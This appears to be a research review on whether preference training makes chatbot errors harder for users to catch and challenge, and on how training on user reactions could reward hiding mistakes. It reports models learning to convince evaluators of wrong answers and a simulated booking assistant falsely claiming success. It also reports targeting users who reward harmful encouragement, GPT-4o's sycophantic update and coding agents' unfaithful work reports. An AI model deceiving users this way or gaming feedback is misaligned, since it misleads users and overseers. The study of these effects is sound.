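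That study involved 19 university students and 40 competition-style mathematics problems. Each student judged eight answers without justifications and eight with them. Chance-corrected agreement between the language models and the students was moderate, at 0.48 without justifications and 0.50 with them. The students did not compare answers from before and after DPO, so this agreement does not show that people and language models would react in the same way to a change in training.

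The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. The gap is about four verdicts out of roughly 150, which is too small to show that the justifications lowered accuracy, but nothing suggests that they helped.

#### Results at each stage

Zhu and colleagues tested Tülu 3.1 and OLMo 2, another open model, at several stages of training on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. GSM8K and MATH500 contain mathematics problems, while MMLU and MMLU-Pro test academic knowledge. The first column of scores below gives the balanced score for the base model, the SFT model, the DPO model and the final release. The other two columns show how the wrong-answer cells changed between SFT and DPO.

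| Model and benchmark | Balanced score at each stage | Wrong answers first accepted | Wrong answers first rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu, GSM8K | 0.737, 0.854, 0.823, 0.839 | 0.717 → 0.602 | 0.872 → 0.824 |
| Tülu, MATH500 | 0.691, 0.755, 0.779, 0.782 | 0.626 → 0.602 | 0.899 → 0.847 |
| Tülu, MMLU | 0.557, 0.624, 0.649, 0.648 | 0.286 → 0.299 | 0.902 → 0.838 |
| Tülu, MMLU-Pro | 0.572, 0.656, 0.681, 0.700 | 0.485 → 0.427 | 0.915 → 0.893 |
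| OLMo, GSM8K | 0.672, 0.799, 0.782, 0.781 | 0.612 → 0.574 | 0.857 → 0.808 |
| OLMo, MATH500 | 0.653, 0.719, 0.773, 0.765 | 0.713 → 0.717 | 0.924 → 0.886 |
| OLMo, MMLU | 0.601, 0.631, 0.648, 0.654 | 0.415 → 0.402 | 0.912 → 0.891 |
| OLMo, MMLU-Pro | 0.582, 0.656, 0.666, 0.678 | 0.580 → 0.510 | 0.950 → 0.928 |

The balanced score dropped from SFT to DPO only on GSM8K. It rose for both models on the other three benchmarks, and the final release scored higher than the base model in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. Zhu and colleagues conclude that training after the base stage does not consistently improve verifiability, which is a rather pessimistic reading of these averages.

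However, the averages combine opposite changes. Between SFT and DPO, scores fell in 14 of the 16 wrong-answer cells and rose in 14 of the 16 right-answer cells. Averaged over all 16 cells of each type, wrong-answer scores fell by about 4 points and right-answer scores rose by about 6.5. After DPO, the raters were more inclined to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. In the human experiment, by contrast, the additional approvals went almost entirely to wrong answers. The wrong-answer cells matter most for pushback, and the balanced score can rise even when they fall.

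Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all responses more fluent, so that explanations of wrong answers lose the clues that would have shown the answers were wrong. They did not test this directly.

#### How much the fall on GSM8K can bear

The fall from 0.717 to 0.602 is the most striking figure but also one of the least reliable, because few wrong answers remained after DPO. Tülu's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 66% to 82% between SFT and DPO, so the number of wrong answers out of 200 fell from about 68 to about 36. Those 36 were split between two cells for each rater. If one cell held a dozen answers, a single changed verdict would move that rater's score by more than 8 points.

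The paper also reports the same measurement of the final Tülu release as 0.656 in its stage-by-stage results and 0.506 in a comparison with other models, although the accuracy is identical in both. It doesn't explain this gap, which is larger than the fall attributed to DPO. The repeated pattern across benchmarks is therefore better evidence than any single result.

The errors that remained after DPO may also have been subtler to begin with. Sorting answers by the rater's first verdict controls for some of this difference, but less strictly than Wen and colleagues' comparison of answers to the same questions. Zhu and colleagues could reduce the problem by scoring only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after DPO.

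The same caution applies to their comparison of more and less capable models. On GSM8K, raters who had first accepted a wrong answer caught the error about 7% of the time when the justification came from DeepSeek-V3 or Grok-4, compared with 47% to 60% for three smaller models. But DeepSeek-V3 made only about eight errors in 200 questions, and the raters were probably weaker than the models they judged. The models also differ in size and in many other ways besides preference training.

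### Changes in the answers themselves

Two other before-and-after comparisons help explain why errors might become harder to catch, although neither measures whether readers catch them. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to above 80%. RLHF also increased four kinds of misleading language in a test about products for sale, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). The increases were smaller, about 4 to 10 points, in a test of political neutrality.

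Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured the probabilities that models assign to their own answers on 22,267 factual questions. They compared base models from five families with the released versions trained to follow instructions. The base models gave wrong answers with an average probability of at least 95% per token on 38 to 104 questions, compared with 560 to 2,061 for the released versions. Part of the increase came from the chat format, but much of it remained when the researchers gave both versions the same plain prompts. In one family for which they had checkpoints from each stage, supervised fine-tuning narrowed the model's choice of answers, and preference training then widened the top choice's lead over the others, even when it was wrong.

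This means that software that warns users when a model assigns a low probability to its answer would flag a smaller share of wrong answers. Users might then get fewer reminders to check, even if the wording of the answers had not changed. Users don't normally see these probabilities, however, so this is not evidence that people would miss more errors.

### Weighing the human and automated evidence

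The two main studies have different weaknesses. Wen and colleagues used real people and compared answers to the same questions, but trained their reading models in a way that encouraged bluffing. Zhu and colleagues tested models that other developers had trained for release, but relied on language models as raters and on changing sets of errors. Both found that readers already examining a wrong answer are less likely to catch the error if the model has had preference training. Their agreement makes the direction of the effect more credible than either study could alone, at least for questions with definite answers.

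The size of the effect is much less certain. If we give the 16 wrong-answer cells equal weight, raters caught about 73% of errors after SFT and 69% after DPO. If look and speak stayed the same, a challenge rate of 15% would fall to about 14%, compared with the 9% implied by the human experiment with the task-specific reward. The smaller drop is probably closer to the truth for ordinary preference training, because the faults that Chandna and colleagues found would tend to exaggerate the effect. But human readers might be easier to persuade than the language models that stood in for them.

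Whether users end up with more unchallenged errors then depends on how much accuracy improves. The next table applies both estimates to 1,000 answers, using the accuracy of the two models after SFT and after DPO.

| Model and benchmark | Wrong answers, SFT → DPO | Unchallenged after SFT (15% challenged) | After DPO (14% challenged) | After DPO (9% challenged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu, GSM8K | 341 → 178 | 290 | 153 | 162 |
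| OLMo, MMLU-Pro | 741 → 727 | 630 | 625 | 662 |

On school mathematics, the gain in accuracy far outweighs even the larger estimate of the loss in detection. On the harder academic questions, accuracy barely improved, so the number of unchallenged errors stays almost the same under the smaller estimate and rises under the larger one.

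## Ruling out ordinary complacency and politeness

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment had to judge every answer. Ordinary users choose whether to look for errors and whether to mention any they find, and they may do less of both for reasons unrelated to preference training. They may stop checking after a hundred good answers, or fix a mistake themselves without telling the chatbot.

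Checking less can even be sensible. Suppose a check takes one minute and finds half of all errors, and an error that gets through costs the user 15 minutes. When 20% of answers are wrong, a check saves an average of

0.2 × 0.5 × 15 = 1.5 minutes,

so it is worth making. When a more accurate model gets only 10% wrong, a check saves 0.75 minutes, which is less than it costs. Over 1,000 answers, a user who checks the old model misses 100 of its 200 errors, and a user who doesn't check the new one misses all 100 of its errors. The challenge rate on wrong answers has fallen to zero and just as many errors get through, although the answers are no more persuasive than before. The user still comes out ahead, having saved 1,000 minutes of checking.

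### Complacency before chatbots

Psychologists first measured this kind of inattention in aviation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose routine varied.

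Participants seem to have paid less attention when the automation performed steadily, whether well or badly, than when its performance visibly changed. The constant group included people whose automation was always poor, so the experiment does not simply show that people relax when a machine works well. Workload also mattered, since participants caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, regardless of how reliability varied.

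Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. They linked it to automation bias, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. They also discussed how complacency is hard to diagnose, since an operator who checks as often as the odds of failure justify will still miss some failures.

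Complacency is therefore an unlikely explanation for what Wen and colleagues found. Their evaluators had only one task and spent at least as long checking the model's answers after its preference training as before. Most chatbot users, by contrast, read answers while working on something else, such as an email or a broken program. For them, complacency could lower *look* in the pushback formula even if *detect* stayed the same.

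### Following a chatbot's wrong advice

People often accept a chatbot's wrong answers when nobody makes them judge those answers. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, who attempted seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to others.

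In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. They followed its advice 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. Access also raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who received more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. The later experiments added time pressure or a reason to be careful.

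| Experiment | Condition | Wrong advice followed, when consulted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | 79.8% |
| 2 | No time limit | 74.6% |
| 2 | 30 seconds per puzzle | 72.3% |
| 3 | No bonus or feedback | 80.0% |
| 3 | Bonus for right answers, and feedback after each puzzle | 57.7% |

The feedback and a bonus of only 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer more than doubled how often people rejected wrong advice. Since the wrong advice came from the same model under the same instructions, the change must have come from the participants. The rejection rate rose by 22 percentage points, about as much as preference training changed the acceptance of wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment. A difference this large in how much two chatbots' users care about being right could alone hide the effect of training or produce a false one.

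The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence because many people reach the tempting wrong answer on their own. Participants who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, compared with 31.5% for those whose chatbot would give wrong advice if consulted. The difference is about 14 points, but people followed the wrong advice on about 42% of these puzzles. If the chatbot affected only those who consulted it, about two-thirds of the errors they copied were on puzzles they would have got wrong anyway.

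Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer uncritically "cognitive surrender". Trust in AI was one of its strongest predictors. In the three experiments combined, people who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt a wrong answer, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or enjoyed effortful thinking were less likely to.

#### Giving up on "I don't know"

A wrong answer can also stop people from noticing that they don't know something. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online texts rarely mention, so their chatbot was almost always wrong and relying on it could not be an efficient way to get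 the right answer.

In the first of five experiments, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no chatbot and 6% when they could consult one. In a repeat that used wrong answers written in advance, the figures were 44% and 3%. In a later experiment that also measured confidence, access to the chatbot without payment for accuracy raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

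Paying participants 10 cents for a right answer and deducting 10 cents for a wrong one helped a little. They asked for advice less often and answered more accurately, but they still seldom declined to answer. With these stakes, answering makes money on average if the chance of being right is above 50%. People with access to the chatbot reported an average confidence of 73.5, so answering was reasonable by their own estimate, and their mistake was to believe the chatbot.

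In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and just seeing it was enough for people to decline only 1% of questions without stakes and 7% with them. But Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether the same answers would have had less effect if they had come from a search engine or a stranger, or if the wording had been clumsier. Shaw and Nave also used one preference-trained model throughout. The two studies show that people readily accept a chatbot's errors, but not how much of that readiness comes from preference training.

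Neither study measured pushback directly, because participants gave their answers to the researchers and had no need to argue with the chatbot. This gap is common. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes skepticism (recognizing that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Nearly all the studies it reviewed measured reliance, but few measured skepticism.

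### Whether experience protects users

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on using chatbots to search for information, participants who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot's answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If users learn to trust a chatbot by seeing it get things right, that experience could make them worse at catching its remaining errors.

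Skill in working with AI seems to have a different effect. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how skillfully users worked with ChatGPT in a sample of WildChat conversations, and compared the ratings with failures that other models had found. In the least skilled group, 24% of conversations contained a failure, and 12% of the failures were visible, meaning that the user reacted. In the most skilled group, 64% of conversations contained a failure, and 59% of the failures were visible.

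This contrast is partly built into the ratings. Claude judged each user's skill from the same transcript, treating passive acceptance as a sign of low skill and critical assessment as a sign of high skill. Users would therefore tend to get higher ratings because they objected to a failure. Testing users' skill before the conversation would avoid this problem.

The skilled users also let many failures pass. About 26% of the most skilled group's conversations contained a failure that drew no reaction, compared with 21% for the least skilled, including conversations in which users caught one failure and missed another. Skilled users brought harder tasks, which gave the model more chances to fail, so the figures don't mean that these users were less alert. But the figures fit the finding from aviation that experts can still miss errors.

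A growing share of less skilled users could also lower the average pushback rate, even if every user and every model behaved as before. Potts and Sudhof found that the share of conversations with the least skilled users rose between 2023 and 2025, while the share with the most skilled stayed low and steady. The rise was smaller after they removed a large batch of conversations that seemed to come from an online bot.

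### When the output looks finished

Users may scrutinize polished work less than a conversational answer. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 multi-turn conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced an artifact, such as code, a document or an interactive tool. Claude Sonnet 4 recorded which of 11 behaviors the user showed in each conversation. Users gave more direction when making an artifact but evaluated the result less.

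| User behavior | Difference in conversations with artifacts |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 points |
| Refining the work over several exchanges | +9.7 points |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 points |
| Checking facts | −3.7 points |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 points |

Anthropic suggests three explanations. Users may assume that work is finished because it looks finished. They may be working on things where factual precision matters less, such as the layout of a web page. Or they may check the work outside the chat, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, because people chose their own tasks and nobody varied how polished the artifacts looked.

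Users gave more direction, which is evidence against a general lack of effort, since users who had given up thinking would be unlikely to specify more. The result also seems to conflict with Biswas and Lin's finding that users often push back on technical work. The categories may explain part of the difference. Someone who writes "it crashes" is challenging the output but has not asked Claude to explain its reasoning, so Anthropic's scheme might count the message only as another round of refinement.

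Programmers do check work outside the chat. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a user whose agent reported that it had changed the code to address a display error. The user rebuilt the program, tried it, and wrote back that it was still broken. Another user reported that a supposed fix was still failing in automated tests. These checks appear in the transcripts only because the work failed. If the program had worked, the user could have moved on without mentioning the check, and the transcript would have looked the same as one in which nobody checked.

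### Noticing an error and saying nothing

Silence after a real error is also ambiguous. Potts and Sudhof told their classifying model that the user in an invisible failure leaves with a false sense of success. But a user who saw the error and kept quiet knows the answer was wrong, and stopped only at the *speak* step.

Disagreeing with another person is socially awkward. The conversation analyst Anita Pomerantz showed in 1984 that speakers usually agree with an opinion promptly and plainly, but delay disagreement, soften it, or begin with partial agreement. People may extend some of this courtesy to chatbots. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that users who see a model as a speaker, assistant or companion easily bring human social expectations to the conversation. However, Saito and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting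 that people express negative emotions more readily to nonhuman agents.

Students in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) corrected errors in a way that would sound polite between people. When ChatGPT gave a mean of 11, one student who evidently already had the right value replied "isnt it 12.167?" ChatGPT apologized and agreed, and the student went on to the next question. Such a correction takes only a few seconds, but the user still has to think it's worthwhile. Someone who has found the right answer and needs no more help gains nothing by telling the chatbot.

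The clearest evidence that people notice errors without objecting comes from a study of a voice assistant. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) followed older adults who used Amazon's Alexa at home for a month. They tried again after 238 errors and made no further attempt after 108, so they evidently noticed most of the errors. Yet the researchers recorded only 27 instances of users answering an error with "no" and 21 of users interrupting Alexa. Users often repeated or rephrased the request, which in a chat log can look like an ordinary new question. They eventually gave up on 43 of the 238 errors they had tried to fix.

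Chatbot users show some of the same habits. Zhang, Liang and Wu (2024), in *When chatbots fail*, identified four ways users cope after a chatbot causes a service failure: seeking support, tackling the problem, accepting it and withdrawing. Users who accept the problem or withdraw may leave no complaint in the transcript. Unhappy users can also become curt. In data from Saito and colleagues, one user who had asked for an Instagram profile replied only "SHORTER". Among messages that followed a dissatisfying answer, the 24 that were consistently easy for their software to detect averaged 27.6 words, while the 30 that stood out mainly when the analysis included the user's previous message averaged 10.4.

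However, people report that they do speak up. In *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), 94.1% of participants said they corrected mistakes or refined their requests by sending a follow-up message, 23.5% said they restarted the conversation, and 5.9% said they did not correct earlier inputs. The percentages fit a group of about 17 people, and the question covered their own mistakes as well as the chatbot's. It also asked how people make corrections, so the answers give little evidence of how many errors they leave uncorrected.

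Indifference probably isn't the main reason users don't point out factual mistakes. In *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, inaccuracy made up only 16% of users' complaints, half the share for misunderstanding what they wanted, but it had the highest average severity, at 6.5 out of 10. None of these studies isolates politeness as a reason for staying quiet. Users who rephrase or leave avoid a disagreement, but they also save effort, which explains the Alexa results at least as well as politeness does.

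### What preference training could add

Most of these reasons for silence would exist without preference training. People became complacent with a simple monitoring routine in 1993, and Alexa users gave up on correcting errors even though no persuasive chatbot was involved. But preference training could strengthen several of these reasons.

| Reason for a missing objection | Likely without preference training? | How preference training could make it worse |
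|---|---|---|
| Experience suggests that checking is unnecessary | Yes | Errors become harder to see, so the model seems more reliable than it is |
| The user is busy | Yes | Longer answers take more time to check |
| The user had no answer of their own | Yes | The model guesses more often instead of admitting ignorance |
| The output looks finished | Yes, but probably less often | Raters reward polish |
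| Objecting takes effort | Yes | The model responds badly to objections, so they seem pointless |
| Objecting feels rude | Possibly | A warmer tone makes the model seem more like a person |

The evidence for these additions is uneven, and the link between warmth and politeness is mostly conjecture. Preference training could plausibly reward guessing. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with invented ones and least satisfied with refusals, in all four conditions. If raters have similar preferences, comparisons between invented answers and admissions of ignorance would train a reward model to favor the invented answers. Marcoccia and colleagues' results suggest that many users would then adopt those answers instead of saying that they don't know.

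Explanations can reduce checking directly. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which adding explanations to a chatbot's answers made people rate them more highly, ask fewer follow-up questions and rely more on wrong answers. This is stronger evidence than the correlations in chat records because the researchers controlled which answers had explanations. Across the studies in the review, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies. Preference training could therefore lower pushback if it added explanations without sources, but might reduce the harm from errors if it rewarded sources.

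Preference training could also cause complacency by hiding the errors that would have kept users alert. Users can judge a model's reliability only from the errors they find. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators detected 59% of errors before the model's task-specific training and 34.9% after it. At those rates, someone who checks every answer from a model that is wrong 20% of the time would find mistakes in 11.8% of answers before training and 7.0% after. The model would seem to make 41% fewer mistakes, although its error rate had not changed.

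If a missed error still loses the user 15 minutes, each check now saves about 1 minute on average instead of 1.8, so it is barely worth the minute it takes. A user who checks less as a result will look complacent, and preference training will have caused that complacency.

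## Checking whether users' reactions feed back into training

Some developers reward models based on how users react. If the reward counts users who don't push back as satisfied, and one round of training makes users less vigilant, the drop in pushback could look like an improvement in the next round.

### How users differ from paid raters

Unlike paid raters, who usually have to choose between two answers, users see one answer and react only if they want to. They might click a thumbs-up, add a heart emoji, copy the text, write back or return the next day, and developers can turn any of these into a reward. The data are cheap and come from the people who use the product, but most answers get no clear reaction.

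Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe the problem with a simple product:

recorded reaction = preference × action.

Preference and action are each 0 or 1, and both must be 1 for a user to copy an answer, so a user who copies an answer liked it. A user who doesn't copy it may have disliked it, or liked it without needing a copy. People often copy good factual answers but seldom copy casual conversation, however much they enjoy it. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate preference and action separately. But even a perfect estimate of preference would show only what users liked, and users may like an answer when they have missed an error in it.

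### What a reward for fewer complaints pays for

Suppose a developer gives an answer a reward of 1 if the user doesn't object and 0 if the user does. The average reward is then 1 minus the pushback rate. The table applies this to the first example of the pushback formula, with users objecting to 5% of right answers throughout.

| Case | Wrong answers | Challenge rate on wrong answers | Average reward | Unchallenged errors per 1,000 answers |
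|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 15% | 0.93 | 170 |
| Half as many errors | 10% | 15% | 0.94 | 85 |
| Look, detect or speak falls by a third | 20% | 10% | 0.94 | 180 |
| No errors | 0% | n/a | 0.95 | 0 |
| Users challenge no errors | 20% | 0% | 0.96 | 200 |

Halving the errors raises the reward by the same amount as making users a third less likely to look for, detect or mention them. Hiding every error raises the reward more than removing every error, because users still object to some correct answers.

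At the starting point, a right answer earns an average reward of 0.95 and a wrong one earns 0.85, a difference of 0.10. If the challenge rate for wrong answers falls to 5%, the difference disappears, and below 5% wrong answers earn more. The incentive to avoid errors therefore weakens as users get worse at catching them. Developers normally combine users' reactions with other rewards, which can restore some of that incentive.

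### Which change training finds first

The theorem by Shapira and colleagues helps to predict whether a model will first become more accurate or merely harder to question. When training pushes only weakly toward higher rewards, the theorem has a simple approximation. For a feature that each answer either has or lacks,

change in the feature's share ≈ (1/β) × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the feature − average reward without it).

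Here p is the share of the starting model's answers that have the feature, and β again sets the penalty for moving away from that model. The term p(1 − p) is largest when half of the answers have the feature and close to zero when almost all or almost none do. A large reward for right answers therefore has little effect at first if the model almost never produces them.

Suppose users object to 15% of wrong answers written in a plain tone, 10% of wrong answers written in an assured tone, and 5% of right answers written in either tone. The model uses each tone half the time, whether or not it is right, and β is 1.

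| Right answers at the start | Change in share of right answers | Change in share of assured answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1.9 points | +0.6 points |
| 2% | +0.15 points | +1.2 points |

Accuracy grows three times as fast as assurance on questions the model already gets right half the time, but on questions it almost always gets wrong, assurance grows about eight times as fast as accuracy.

An assured tone may also have an advantage that the formula leaves out, because a model can use it on every subject, while learning the right deadline for one application helps with only one question. Some ways of being more accurate, such as checking arithmetic, also carry over to other questions. With stronger training, the order can change because a few rare answers with very high rewards can dominate.

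### An early experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model could learn to hide failures from simulated users. They trained small language models on ratings from other language models playing the users. The training method needed only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each conversation, without a second answer for comparison.

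In one scenario, an assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the failure, and they had little chance of detecting the error themselves, so the ratings rewarded hiding it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip.

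Williams and colleagues then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the assistant from learning to lie about bookings, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead, which was harder to spot.

In another scenario, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful behavior, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging them, it learned to recognize those users and encourage them, while giving the others appropriate advice. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it has less opportunity to target that rater's weaknesses.

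No real people took part, the researchers chose scenarios where they expected problems, and the models are now old. The experiment shows that training on user ratings can teach a model to hide its failures, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real products.

### Training on "Love" reactions

Meta has tested training on reactions from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the "Love" reaction that people can add to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions. They trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the predicted Love reactions. The researchers randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million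 prompts.

| Measure | No Love reward | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from a separate reward model trained on expert raters' comparisons. These scores fell by about 4% with the moderate weight and 16% with the high weight. The answers became more cheerful but hardly changed in length.

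The "bye" figures reflect a shortcut to earning hearts. Users often added a heart to a friendly farewell, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the high weight sometimes said goodbye for no reason, and repeated it turn after turn when the user's messages were unclear.

Both versions trained for Love reactions also ended their answers with about half as many follow-up questions. The count included offers such as "How can I help you further?", so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the models checked their understanding less. But a user who has just been told goodbye has less reason to write back, which could reduce the number of objections in the chat records without any change in accuracy. Han and colleagues did not count objections.

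The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues expected it to improve only tone or style. A reward that scores right and wrong answers about equally gives a model almost no incentive to be accurate, so any incentive for accuracy had to come from the other rewards.

Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly because they correlated with return visits. A 10-point increase in a user's rate of Love reactions on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The researchers suggest exploring retention as a signal in future. Retention would also miss errors that users never discover, since users have no reason to leave over them.

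### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company considers these ratings often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user ratings probably amplified the problem, because they can favor agreeable answers.

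A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's earlier statement, which blames too much focus on short-term feedback.

User reactions also helped the update pass review. A small number of users tried the model before its release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. If user approval is both a training reward and a release test, the test is likely to miss the same problems as the reward.

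After the release, however, OpenAI's monitoring included user feedback, and within days the company concluded that the model was misbehaving. Users' reactions may therefore have helped expose the problem as well as cause it.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the case can't isolate the effect of the ratings. It also doesn't show that users challenged fewer factual errors.

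### Approval of conversations that may mislead users

Ratings from Claude users suggest that people sometimes approve of conversations that could harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, looked for three kinds of potential harm:

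- **Distorted beliefs.** The assistant might confirm a user's theory that colleagues are spying on them.
- **Distorted value judgments.** A user might let the assistant decide whether their partner is a bad person.
- **Distorted actions.** A user might send a breakup message exactly as the assistant wrote it.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these received a larger share of thumbs-ups than the average rated conversation. The pattern held across subjects, so higher ratings for personal conversations do not fully explain it.

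In some conversations, the user's messages suggested that the harm had already happened. Approval was still above average when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted or made a judgment against their own values. Sharma and colleagues note that the signs of the last two harms often included regret, which helps explain the low ratings. Users who still believed something false had no reason to give a bad rating, so a reward based on these ratings would have favored the answers that misled them.

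The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more careful answers. Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs were also rare, making up 0.076% of a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025.

#### What the reward model preferred

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model trained to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless would discourage potentially harmful answers. They wrote 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a harmful answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. To imitate stronger training, the researchers chose the answer that the reward model scored highest from increasingly large sets of these answers. The share of chosen answers that were potentially harmful changed little as the sets grew.

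The reward model therefore did not reliably discourage these answers, but it did not favor them as strongly as the users' ratings would suggest. The result is approximate because the model that classified the answers sometimes classified similar ones differently. It is also weak evidence about ordinary use, because the prompts were chosen to cause problems.

### Why approval is not the same as less pushback

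A user can both push back and approve, for example by correcting a wrong deadline and then clicking thumbs-up on the better answer. A user who believes the wrong date may close the tab without doing either.

The extra Love reactions were also far rarer than pushback. In Meta's test, the 28% increase amounted to about 28 extra Love reactions per 100,000 messages. In Biswas and Lin's data, users checked or challenged about 22,000 of every 100,000 answers they replied to. Even if every extra Love reaction had replaced an objection, a pushback rate that high would barely have changed. But the more cheerful tone could have affected many users who never add a Love reaction. Han and colleagues could have measured this effect because the test randomly assigned users to models, but they counted Love reactions instead.

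In the conversations they flagged, Sharma and colleagues found that users who asked Claude for moral verdicts rarely disputed the answer. The researchers did not compare these conversations with others, so this does not show that users objected less than usual.

Some objections also made the answers worse. In one group of conversations about health myths and conspiracy theories, the assistant dropped its caution after users pushed back. A reward for avoiding complaints would favor giving in to these users even sooner.

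### Rewards based on the next message

A user's next message is closer to pushback than a heart reaction is. Its meaning is often unclear, as the earlier satisfaction measures showed, but the effect on training depends on how developers handle the unclear messages.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on messages from WildChat. In an initial sample, 17% of follow-up messages were negative, 82% neutral and 1% positive. They gave an answer one point if the user rejected it, two if the user corrected it, three if the user engaged with it positively and four if the user was clearly satisfied. They left out most answers that drew a neutral reply, so the absence of a complaint usually didn't count in an answer's favor.

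Peng and colleagues counted a neutral reply as positive if the user reacted positively to a nearby answer on the same topic, which could reward an error that the user had missed. They also treated relevant follow-up questions as a sign of positive engagement, so a question such as "Where does the notice say Friday?" might raise an answer's score even though the user is checking the answer.

The larger version of the resulting reward model scored 69.7% on a test of whether style could mislead it, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On a test of factual correctness, it scored 65.6%, compared with 64.4%. These results are evidence that learning from user reactions need not teach a model to value appearance over truth. Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong, though these complaints cover only the errors that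 users noticed.

Mistaken complaints can badly damage a reward model. Some WildChat users objected when a model correctly refused a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 labels based on such objections in a data set of 186,000. On a test of preferring proper refusals, the smaller version of their reward model scored 90.4% with the corrections and 28.5% without them. In the pushback formula, these complaints count toward f, the rate at which users object to right answers.

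Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid scoring the user's satisfaction at all. They calculate how probable the model finds each word of its answer, first without the user's next message and then with it:

training signal = log [P(word, given the conversation and the next message) / P(word, given the conversation)].

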